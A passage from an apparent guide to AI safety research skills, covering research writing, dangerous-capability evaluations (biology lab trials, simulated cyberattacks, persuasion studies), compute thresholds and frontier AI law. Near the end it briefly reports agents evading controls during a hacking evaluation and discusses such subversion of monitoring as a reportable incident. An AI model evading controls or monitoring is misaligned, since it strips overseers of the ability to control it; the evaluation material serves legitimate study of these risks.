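The main reply is that people need shared concepts to disagree precisely. The reader who offered a simpler explanation of the Hugging Face attack could have disagreed more clearly by naming the premise it was meant to challenge. Field's reading experiment suggests that short texts do not easily change opinions, though a 30-hour course may have more effect than a five-minute passage. Courses may also attract people who already agree with them, in which case recruiting different people would do more for diversity than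 changing the syllabus.

This shared background has not kept researchers on the field's original questions. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, while work on robustness, defences, capability control and threat modelling together rose from 18% to 60% as researchers turned to large language models. Such a large shift towards one kind of system could create its own blind spots.

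## Writing and communication

Alignment researchers write throughout a project, and the writing often changes the research. In *Tips On Empirical Research Slides*, James Chua and John Hughes describe how Chua used to spend one or two days preparing slides for a weekly meeting. While making them, he would notice that his error bars were too wide or that he had forgotten a control. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Perez says writing a paper usually takes two to four weeks or more, partly because researchers discover missing experiments once they try to make their point clearly. Nanda (2025), in *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, says he has often understood an idea properly only after writing it up.

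### Five forms of research writing

The reader of a weekly update is usually a mentor who has several projects and must decide what the researcher should do next. Chua and Hughes start with a slide that recalls the last meeting and states whether the experiment worked. The mentor then looks for ways a successful result could be wrong, or for the cause of a failure. Both tasks require the prompt, the sample size and labelled axes, because the mentor can't criticise an experiment from its conclusion alone. The update ends with a ranked list of next steps. Perez finds it easier to rank someone else's list than to come up with one, since the researcher knows the details better. He also asks for a short message after each full day of work, covering what the person did, what they plan to do and what is slowing them down. If the message omits one or two details of the set-up, he may be unable to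 interpret the result, and he may not read the clarification for another 12 hours.

An experiment plan has to let its reader decide whether the experiment is worth running. It should name the rival explanations and the result that each one predicts, as in the earlier test of whether a coding assistant was lying. Written predictions also let readers tell results that confirmed a prediction from results explained only afterwards, which are weaker evidence. The order of the steps matters too. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who studies attacks on machine learning systems, starts with the part most likely to fail. He begins about five times as many papers as he finishes (Carlini, 2026, *How to win a best paper award*), so finding a fatal problem early saves him a lot of time.

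A paper is written for strangers, who decide first whether to keep reading, then whether to believe its claims, and finally whether to build on them. Farquhar (2024), in *How to Write ML Papers*, expects most people to read only the abstract, so it has to give casual readers the main finding and help experts decide whether to read the rest. Nanda suggests, half jokingly, spending equal time on the abstract, the introduction, the figures, and everything else combined. Readers who want to check the claims need much more detail. Some interpretability methods give useless results when misapplied, so a setting that seemed trivial to the writer may determine whether the finding holds. People who want to build on the work also need code that runs on their own machines.

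Posts on forums such as LessWrong can include things that researchers believe but cannot fully defend. Nanda regrets that papers leave out much of this, such as which steps were hard, how experiments went wrong, what people tend to misunderstand and what the researcher suspects is going on. These details can help readers decide whether to attempt something similar and avoid the same mistakes. Readers can also correct posts in public. For example, Chua and Hughes recommend putting an error bar on each result, and a commenter replied that a question about a difference needs an error bar on the difference. Suppose two models agree with mistaken users in 42% and 49% of 700 questions each. Their separate 95% error bars overlap, but the interval for the gap runs from about 2 to 12 percentage points, which is evidence of a real difference.

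Non-experts reading a briefing have to decide whether to act on a result they cannot check, so the writer has to work out its practical consequences. For the "99% accurate" sabotage monitor described earlier, an official needs to know that staff would investigate about 100 alarms for every real case. The writer also has to start from what the reader already knows. When Carlini submitted a paper on stealing the weights of a neural network to a conference of theoretical cryptographers, he spent the first three pages persuading them that the problem was a form of cryptanalysis, the study of breaking ciphers. He considers those the most important pages of the paper.

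### One result written three ways

Suppose a team wants to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with users whether or not they are right. It fine-tunes a model on examples of polite disagreement, then asks it 1,000 factual questions in which the user states a wrong answer. The model agrees with the user 42% of the time. On separate sets of 1,000 similar questions, the original model agrees 52% of the time, and a control copy, which had the same amount of fine-tuning on unrelated text, agrees 49% of the time. The team could report this in three ways:

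| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Overclaim | "We solve sycophancy in language models." |
| Vague hedge | "Our results suggest that fine-tuning may help to reduce sycophancy in some settings." |
| Specific claim | "When users stated a wrong answer, our model agreed with them 42% of the time, against 49% for a control with the same amount of unrelated fine-tuning (1,000 questions each; 95% interval for the gap, 3 to 11 points). We trained one model once, and did not test users who were right." |

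The overclaim contradicts the team's data, in which the model still agrees with 42% of mistaken users. It also extends a result from one model to all language models, and a developer who believed it might stop testing for sycophancy.

The vague hedge sounds modest and is true, but it would be equally true if the gap had been half a point. "May" and "some settings" rule out almost nothing, so a developer cannot tell from the sentence that the result was fairly clear, or decide whether the method is worth trying.

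The specific claim gives the size of the effect and compares it with something relevant. Without the control, the team would have credited its method with a 10-point drop, although 3 of those points may come from fine-tuning of any kind. The interval around the remaining 7-point gap is about 4.4 points either way, calculated like the earlier one for bad answers before and after fine-tuning. With 300 questions per model, the interval for the same gap would run from about −1 to 15 points, and the team could not rule out that its method did nothing.

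A gap this large would occur about 0.2% of the time if the method had no effect. Nanda cites a study of 103 attempts to repeat psychology experiments, in which 74% of findings with a p-value of 0.5% or less were replicated, compared with 28% of those between 0.5% and 5%. Machine learning experiments may differ, but these figures are a reason not to treat a p-value of 5% as strong enough evidence.

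The stated limitation matters most for alignment. Every user in the test was mistaken, so a model that contradicted everyone would have scored perfectly. By stating this, the team shows readers which experiment to run next and what result would make the method useless.

Nanda sorts claims by strength. The weakest is an existence proof, the claim that something happened at least once, and one trustworthy example is enough to support it. A narrow claim covers particular conditions, as the team's does, and a systematic claim is about what generally happens. To claim that its method generally reduces sycophancy, the team would have to test more models and more kinds of question. For completeness, Nanda also includes guarantees, but he has never seen a convincing one in deep learning. He accepts hedges such as "there is suggestive evidence that", which make clear how strong the evidence for a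 definite claim is.

Drafts can also lack a claim. *Common research advice 2*, a blog post by a researcher who reviews junior colleagues' work, describes sections with many paragraphs, up to ten figures and no clear point. About half of the writers can state the point clearly when asked, and the researcher tells them to write it down. The others have not yet worked out what they want to say. The researcher also warns against cutting too much, because readers may need a lot of context to understand a key claim.

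### When to begin writing, and other disagreements

Experienced researchers disagree about when to start writing a paper. Carlini often writes the conclusion before doing any research, imagining that every experiment has gone as well as possible. If he can only repeat the results in the conclusion, he drops the project. Chua and Hughes include the current story of the paper in their weekly slides and revise it as results arrive. Perez keeps a running document of results from the start but treats writing the paper as a separate phase at the end. Nanda advises starting the paper once researchers have learned something they would be comfortable defending and have checked the critical experiments, if possible by rewriting the code in a different way. For conference papers, he recommends switching to writing about a month before the deadline.

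These researchers disagree less than they seem to, because they are writing for different purposes. Carlini drafts a conclusion early to test whether a question matters, while Nanda is describing the text that others will read. But a researcher who likes an early story may overlook results that contradict it, and predicting results in advance only partly prevents this. In one project, Nanda worked out which algorithm a small network should learn before his team had its key evidence. He felt very confident, but later work found that a different explanation was correct. A researcher who drafts a conclusion early should therefore also write down what result would make it false.

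They also differ on the paper itself:

| Question | Nanda | Carlini | Farquhar |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many ideas? | One to three related claims | One | Two to four listed contributions |
| How should the abstract begin? | With an uncontroversial sentence that places the topic | Usually with the topic, sometimes with the result | With what the paper achieved |
| Where does uncertainty go? | The abstract can end with the standard of evidence | Not in the abstract, which should give a clean but true version | Mainly in the discussion of limitations |
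| Is a conclusion useful? | Often not | Yes, to explain why the result matters | Mostly not |

The opening sentence has little effect on what readers believe, but the treatment of uncertainty can have a large effect. If most people read only the abstract, they will never see a limitation on page eight. A company could then trust a test for hidden goals that works on only one kind of model. An abstract can follow Carlini's rule and still be honest, because a phrase such as "in one model, on factual questions" limits a claim without hedging it. All three researchers advise including a specific number.

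Perez's criteria for collaborators put most of the weight on speed and only 5% on clear communication. The criteria describe people on projects that he helps to direct, and by communication he means mainly messages, plots and presentations within the team. He requires a separate set of writing tips for any paper on which he is the main supervisor. The low weight therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with Nanda's view that research matters only if people read, understand and build on it.

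None of these researchers has tested their advice by comparing similar papers written in different ways. The nearest thing to evidence is Carlini's account of a paper on membership inference, the task of working out whether a particular example was in a model's training data. He says the paper's exact method no longer matters much, but people still cite it because it explained the problem better than earlier work. He also attributes awards largely to luck.

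### What public work tells employers

Leaders in the 80,000 Hours survey strongly emphasised publishing one's work, according to Barnes. They suggested writing posts and comments, making videos, and building useful things (including with AI) and showing them to others. They want evidence that an applicant can do the work and is proactive, energetic and reasonable.

The employers interviewed by MATS said they learn more about a candidate from having worked with them, or from a trusted colleague's strong endorsement, than from publications. They also suggested that mentors write a structured evaluation of each fellow, covering communication quality, research taste, execution speed and independence. Public work is therefore probably most valuable to people whom no trusted researcher can yet vouch for. A forum post can also lead to a collaboration, and later to a reference. Carlini recommends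 emailing researchers partial solutions to problems that interest them, and one of his award-winning papers began this way.

Both sources report what employers say they value. MATS's current form has no separate score for communication, so its data cannot show whether clear writers do better research or find jobs more easily. Conference acceptance is also an unreliable measure of quality. In 2021, NeurIPS gave some papers to two sets of reviewers, and Nanda cites the disappointing agreement between them as a reason to care more about doing work that other safety researchers respect.

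### Whether polish still matters

Farquhar argued in 2024 that neat figures and careful prose are informative because they take effort, and a researcher who takes trouble over them may also have taken trouble over the code, although he acknowledged many exceptions. The objection is that AI tools now let anyone produce a paper that looks careful, so readers can infer much less from polish about the person who submitted it. For example, skills.sh's *AI Paper Writing* turns Nanda's advice into instructions for AI tools, and Orchestra Research's *Research Paper Writing*, which covers the process from experiment design to submission, comes installed by default with the AI agent Hermes.

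The objection is right about polish, but a good claim depends on more than prose. An AI system can write all three sycophancy reports equally fluently, but the specific claim requires someone to have run a control. Readers can give more weight to what is harder to fake, such as working code, randomly chosen examples and a limitation that only someone familiar with the experiment would notice.

Farquhar advised almost everyone against letting AI draft their text. He argued that good writers did it better, bad writers needed the practice, and both would learn more about their work by describing it themselves. He also found AI prose long-winded and poor at explaining new ideas. Models have improved greatly since 2024, so that complaint may no longer hold, but the argument about learning does not depend on how well models write. Nanda suggests asking a model for a first draft to overcome writer's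 block, partly because irritation with a bad draft can get a writer started, but he says not to copy it into the paper.

Nanda and Farquhar also use AI to test their understanding or text. Nanda recommends giving a model the research notes, asking for the main points, and checking what it missed or got wrong. Farquhar asks a model to paraphrase a passage, since a wrong paraphrase often means the original was unclear. He also asks it to act as a harsh reviewer, but warns that it may need several requests before it is critical enough, because many models tend to agree with the writer.

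## Domain expertise for research on dangerous capabilities and misuse

A clearly written result can still mislead if the researchers misunderstand the activity they tested. This is a particular problem for evaluations of whether a model would help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack. Researchers call such help "uplift", the change in what people can do when they have access to AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

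A machine learning researcher can run such an evaluation correctly without knowing whether the score matters. Suppose an attack takes four steps, and an unskilled attacker has a 90% chance of completing each of the first three but only a 5% chance of completing the fourth. The chance of completing the attack is 0.9³ × 0.05, or about 3.6%. A model that guarantees success on the first three steps raises this only to 5%. A model that is useless for those steps but raises the fourth from 5% to 25% raises the total to about 18%. An evaluation that covered only the first three steps would rate the safer model as the more dangerous one. Evaluators cannot tell which step is hardest from the models' answers, so they need someone who has done similar work.

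### What the expert adds at each stage

The expert's first task is to find the step that limits an attacker. That step may depend on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to put into words, or on something a chatbot can do little to help with, such as obtaining materials or avoiding notice. For this reason, the Chem Bio team at the UK's AISI does threat modelling, and its *Expression of Interest* describes the aim as understanding "realistic pathways to harm".

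The next step is to write a harmless task that tests the limiting skill, which an expert can often do. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, says there may be no obvious best choice of task, so evaluators should explain how they chose theirs. Small choices in task design can change the result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), participants in one long exercise were given the published paper it was based on. The researchers think this probably reduced the measurable benefit of AI, because people without AI no longer had to find the key source themselves.

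The task also needs a human baseline, a measure of how well people do without the model. Zhang and colleagues had 57 novices work on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert baseline. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues, so the result does not show that these novices would beat a specialist who had a day and a laboratory nearby. Choosing novices is also difficult because evaluators can't recruit terrorists. *STREAM (ChemBio)* points out that if a company tests its own employees, they may have more technical skill than many of the people it is worried about.

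Grading takes expertise because a wrong answer can look right. Suppose a model gives ten steps of advice and makes one mistake, at the step where most attempts fail. A grader who gives a point per step would award 9 out of 10, while an expert might award zero. A non-expert can also grade too harshly, by deducting points when an answer omits something that any practitioner would do automatically.

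Researchers then have to interpret the scores. In the study of computer-based problems, models working alone often outscored the novices using them, so the novices' scores may understate what a more practised user could get from the same models.

Finally, researchers have to decide what not to publish. Naming the step where a model helps most could guide an attacker, but if a report gives no details, other researchers can't check its findings. A domain expert can judge which details would add to what is already public.

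### A randomized trial in a physical laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps people do laboratory work, not only answer questions about it. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants received goals but no instructions for reaching them. The materials were not dangerous to people, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

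The primary endpoint, the outcome chosen in advance as the main test, was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Far fewer people managed this than anyone had predicted. The table converts the percentages into numbers of people:

| | Internet only (76 people) | AI and internet (77 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8%, about 14 people | 40.4%, about 31 people |
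| Forecast by subject experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0%, about 9 people | 27.0%, about 21 people |
| Result | 6.6%, 5 people | 5.2%, 4 people |

With so few successes, the trial could detect only a very large effect. The researchers used a one-sided Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference, and required a probability below 5%. Given five successes in the internet group, 12 in the AI group would have given a probability of about 6.4% and 13 would have given 4.1%. The AI group therefore needed 13 successes, which is a success rate more than two and a half times the internet group's.

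If AI really doubled the odds of success, about 12% of the AI group, or nine or ten people, would be expected to succeed, which is too few for the trial to detect the effect reliably. Hong and colleagues estimate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The trial found no significant difference between the groups, but concluding that AI does not help would be an overclaim.

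A larger trial would help, but it would have to be very large. By a standard approximation, a trial needs about 440 people per group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success from a base rate of 6.6%. If about 55% of the internet group succeeded, as they did at growing cells, the trial would need about 150 per group. The choice of which outcome to measure can therefore matter more than the budget.

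Requiring several successes in a row quickly lowers the overall success rate. The researchers planned the trial assuming that 53%, 58.5% and 42% of the internet group would succeed at the three tasks, respectively. If success at each task were independent of the others, only 13% would succeed at all three. They expected 18.8% because they assumed that people who succeeded at growing cells would also tend to succeed at producing the virus.

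An easier endpoint may not measure what limits an attacker. In the AI group, 53 of 77 people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 42 of 76 in the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059). But even a clear improvement would be little evidence of added risk if growing cells is not what stops an attacker. A useful endpoint has to be close to the limiting step and still within reach of some beginners in eight weeks. Judging this takes experience of which tasks beginners fail, how they fail, and whether those who get halfway usually finish.

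Laboratory experience also affects where to set the pass mark. After the trial, but before learning which group each participant was in, the researchers lowered the pass mark for producing the virus to a fifth of the original. Participants had received only small amounts of one ingredient, and the new mark matched what the trial's staff could achieve. Changing a criterion after collecting data is normally suspect, but the researchers could not have known which group the change would favour.

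The main problem, however, was that the tasks proved much harder than expected, even though the researchers had consulted experts and run pilot tests. They recommend larger pilot studies to measure how often beginners succeed, instead of relying on estimates.

The other results suggest a modest benefit from AI. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached the step. A model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, although the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI submitted their first requests for DNA assembly materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones, because the models often suggested wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video shows technique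 better than text does.

The trial is far larger than earlier laboratory studies, two of which had 8 and 10 participants, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). But it tested models from mid-2025, and newer models may help more. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate. An advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publishing the results and approved publication.

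### A simulated cyberattack

Cyber evaluations can often do without human participants, because a model can carry out the attack itself and a computer can check each step. AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploring the network to taking full control, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in spring 2026, was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model completed 16.

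Counting steps avoids the weakness of the laboratory trial's endpoint, since an attempt that fails at step 25 still provides information. But the steps are not equally hard, and someone with experience of attacking networks has to judge which of them would stop a real intruder. Attempts are also easy to repeat in a simulation. If each has a 30% chance of success, three attempts give a 66% chance of at least one success. But a real attacker might not get three attempts, because the first could alert the defenders. AISI's simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI concludes only that the model can attack small, poorly defended networks once it has access to them.

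Failures need expert interpretation too. The same model could not finish "Cooling Tower", a simulation focused on the systems that run industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching those systems, so its score doesn't show how well it could attack them. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the model finished "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts and "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10. The rise from 3 to 6 on "The Last Ones" could easily be luck, since two equally capable versions would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time. Finishing "Cooling Tower", which the earlier version never did, is better evidence of progress.

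In cyber, the human baseline is how long a task takes an expert, rather than a success rate. For its collection of shorter tasks, AISI timed experts on more than a third and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It has only a few timings for the six longest tasks, which take people eight hours or more. These tasks matter most for the newest models and are the most expensive to time.

### Persuasion

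Social scientists bring similar expertise to persuasion, another ability that people could misuse. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, held a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political, to show how much ratings change without any attempt to persuade. The researchers registered their plans in advance. They also paid bonuses of up to £1,000 to make it less likely that weak motivation explained the humans' results.

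The AI systems moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary online workers did, but only 4.6 points further than elite debaters did. When the researchers limited the systems to human message lengths and typing speeds, they did no better than debaters who had practised against them. The systems' advantage therefore seems to depend on producing a lot of text quickly, and may not carry over to spoken conversation.

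The results also depend on when they are measured. Among people who answered again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The researchers also measured behaviour, because earlier work had found that effects on opinions and on actions can be unrelated. They gave people £1 and asked for donations to a charity. Compared with the control conversation, professional fundraisers raised 6.6 pence more per person and the AI raised 21.3 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

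### Skills for research with human participants

Experiments on people need skills that a machine learning degree rarely teaches, such as recruiting suitable participants, choosing a fair comparison, getting ethics approval and interpreting what people say in interviews. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Technical, governance and social researchers said they would value more human research than they currently do.

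Technical researchers, however, had a weaker preference than social researchers for human methods over alternatives such as automated benchmarks, and they collaborated less across disciplines. They also rated uncertainty about methods as a greater barrier, at 1.9 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.87 for social researchers. Their doubts are partly justified, because even some interviewees who favour human research criticised existing trials as badly designed.

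Money and time were larger barriers for the sample as a whole. One interviewee needed about $300,000 for a study that never went ahead, while another estimated that computational work costs under $1,000 per paper. The study may overstate enthusiasm for human research, because most participants came through a conference on safe and ethical AI and people already interested in human research were probably more likely to agree to an interview. Bo and colleagues also warn against "human-washing", or adding human participants only to make a study look valid.

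### What evaluators ask of domain experts

Recent job advertisements for these roles put subject expertise first. AISI's *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio*, open until September 2026, asks for a PhD in a field such as virology or microbiology, or equivalent experience. Candidates must understand advanced AI well enough to discuss an evaluation's design and weaknesses, but they need not be machine learning researchers. They should be able to write scoring rubrics, notice when others overinterpret results, explain uncertainty to officials and handle sensitive information discreetly. The selection process includes a take-home test of subject expertise, and the job requires a security clearance.

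A June 2026 Alan Turing Institute advertisement for research on AI-enabled cyberattacks requires practical experience in areas such as penetration testing (attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses). Professional certificates or equivalent experience can replace a degree. Applicants need a working understanding of modern AI, but deep machine learning expertise is "welcome but not required".

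These advertisements suggest that employers expect experts to learn enough machine learning on the job, but they don't show that experts learn it faster than machine learning researchers learn biology or security. Training times suggest that they do. ARENA's bootcamp takes four to five weeks for people who can already program, while a doctorate in virology takes years. In the laboratory trial, only 9 of 153 beginners, working without a teacher, completed the core tasks in about 150 hours. The difference may be smaller in cyber, where machine learning researchers already know how to program.

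The expertise required also depends on how much machine learning the job involves. AISI's *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* role covers specialised AI models that design or analyse biological molecules, and requires both knowledge of computational biology and hands-on experience training, adapting or evaluating models. To evaluate general chatbots, AISI can instead put a virologist and a machine learning researcher on the same team, provided each knows enough to question the other's work.

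## Knowledge needed for governance and policy research

An evaluation affects what happens to a model only if someone with the power to act uses the result. Governance researchers study who should have that power, what rules they should apply, and how to check that AI companies and governments follow them. The work divides into technical governance, policy research and work inside government.

### Three kinds of work

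People in technical governance measure and check what AI developers do. They estimate how much computing power went into a model, audit companies against safety rules, and look for ways to verify compliance with agreements. They need engineering knowledge and enough law to know what their measurements have to prove.

The US restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, so officials want to know where exported chips are. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the chip maker Nvidia will require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips. One possible method is to send a chip a request that only it can answer, and time the reply. Light travels 3,000 km in 10 milliseconds, so a chip that replies within that time is at most 1,500 km away. But the test doesn't show who is using the chip. Chinese developers could rent computing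 power on restricted chips in data centres outside China, a loophole that the US Commerce Department addressed with a separate rule on 16 November. An engineer who didn't know about this loophole might perfect the location check without addressing the larger problem.

Policy researchers work out what governments or companies should do. Sam Clarke, who interviewed a small number of people hiring in AI governance, says a proposal should specify the office that will act, the legal authority it will use, the rule it will introduce, the technical details and what could go wrong. Few people can do this, because it takes both judgement about whether a policy is good overall and detailed knowledge of how officials would carry it out.

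*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states use an existing platform for financial regulators to exchange confidential reports from AI companies. To test this idea, a researcher would start by reading New York's law, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. It allows the responsible office to pass incident reports to "other governmental entities" and exempts those reports from New York's public records law. The researcher would then have to find out whether a state that received the reports could be forced to publish them under its own records law.

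Government officials write the rules, negotiate them and apply them to particular companies. In New York, a new office called DIGIT will do this within the department that regulates banks and insurers. Its staff will review incident reports and receive regular summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. They need to know the procedures, protect confidential information and make decisions before they have all the facts.

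People can try this kind of work through fellowships. According to IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*, fellows at this policy institute draft briefings, organise meetings, review draft legislation and work on technical guidelines. AI companies also employ people to build internal agreement on policies, which Clarke says takes strong social skills and an understanding of how the company makes decisions.

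### Calculating training compute

Several laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations performed to train a model, to decide which models they cover. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its provider then has extra duties, such as reporting serious incidents. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to estimate a model's training compute.

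For many large language models, the formula is

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. When the model processes a token, it multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a sum, which makes two operations. Computing the gradients takes about four more. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs

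6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

or 63% of the threshold.

Both inputs are easy to get wrong. D counts a token every time the model trains on it. In one of the European Commission's examples, a model trains on 61 billion tokens 164 times over, so using the size of the dataset for D would make the estimate 164 times too small. P counts only the parameters used for each token, which in a mixture-of-experts model is a fraction of the total. If such a model has 700 billion parameters but uses 70 billion at a time, setting P to 700 billion makes the estimate about ten times too large.

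The formula also covers only the main training run, while the Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even data the developer throws away. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, because there are no gradients to compute. Suppose 3 trillion of the model's 15 trillion training tokens are synthetic, and the developer chose them from 12 trillion that a model of the same size generated. The developer then trains the model with reinforcement learning on 4 trillion tokens of its own answers.

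| Activity | Operations per parameter per token | Total operations |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 15 trillion tokens | 6 | 6.30 × 10²⁴ |
| Generating 12 trillion synthetic tokens | 2 | 1.68 × 10²⁴ |
| Generating 4 trillion tokens of answers for reinforcement learning | 2 | 0.56 × 10²⁴ |
| Training on those answers | 6 | 1.68 × 10²⁴ |
| Total | | 10.22 × 10²⁴ |

The model is now just above the threshold, although the simple formula put it well below. The AI Act lists pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples of what to count, but not reinforcement learning, so including it relies on the Commission's general rule. New York's law lists reinforcement learning.

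Providers can also estimate compute by multiplying the number of GPUs, the time in seconds, each GPU's peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. At half the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, which the Commission puts at 989 trillion operations per second, the original 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations would take about 3.5 million GPU-hours. If the GPUs ran at 80% of peak speed, the same GPU-hours would mean about 10²⁵ operations, so an outsider who knows only the GPU-hours can't tell which side of the threshold the model is on. The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%, as long as providers document their assumptions.

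Even an exact compute figure would be an imperfect guide to danger. When a small model learns to imitate a larger model's answers, its provider doesn't have to count the compute used to train the larger model, so the small model can be very capable while its counted compute stays low. The law partly allows for this, because the Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk on other grounds, including its number of parameters and the size of its dataset, as Paul Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations* explains.

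Under the guidelines, alignment researchers who fine-tune someone else's model become providers under the Act if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For the 70-billion-parameter model, a third is 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations. Fine-tuning all its weights on 10,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, 500,000 times less.

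### Laws on frontier AI in late 2026

A governance researcher needs to know which rules are in force and who enforces them. For example, the EU's obligations for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine providers until 2 August 2026. The absence of fines before then does not show whether companies were complying. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

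In the United States, three states have passed laws on the most powerful models. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), all three use the same core template. New York's version covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure, and puts the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The laws differ in their dates and in some important requirements:

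| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audits | Not required | Not required | Every year from 1 January 2028 |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that New York has opened a portal where large developers must register by 1 January. The state's attorney general also announced a unit to enforce AI law on 17 November, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. In Illinois, companies will report incidents to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Both states shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an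 imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Researchers also need to know how a law can change after a governor signs it. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators would pass amendments bringing it closer to California's law, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California*. The amending bill repealed and replaced the original article. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the new version defines large developers by revenue instead of compute. A researcher who relies on the December text will analyse the wrong companies.

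Official documents also differ in legal force. The Commission can amend or withdraw its guidelines, for example in response to rulings by the EU's highest court. Its code of practice is voluntary, but following it is a simple way to show compliance, and companies that don't sign may face more requests for information. In the US, an executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order did not repeal any of them, and the privacy group EPIC argues that the president has no power to repeal them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

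Congress could override state laws, but by early December 2026 it had not passed a comprehensive AI law. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, the leading House proposal, would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that one of the bill's two sponsors outlined a new version on 19 November that would let stronger state laws survive. A researcher who wants to propose that other states copy Illinois's audits has to follow this bill, because the original version might have made that proposal pointless.

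### Applying legal definitions to technical evidence

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows why researchers need to read definitions carefully. New York's law did not apply to it, but similar incidents could fall under the law from 2027. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophe involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Nothing known about the break-in fits these three.

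In the fourth kind of reportable incident, a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The behaviour must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and it doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI's agents evaded controls during an evaluation designed to test hacking rather than deception, though they rarely appeared to be trying to deceive people. Deciding whether such an incident is reportable would take someone who can interpret the transcripts and a lawyer who can say what counts as a deceptive technique. They would have to work quickly, because the 72-hour reporting period starts once the company has good reason to believe an incident has occurred.

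The answer might be different under the EU's rules. The Commission counts serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as "serious incidents", and it specifically mentions cyberattacks. It doesn't require evidence of deception.

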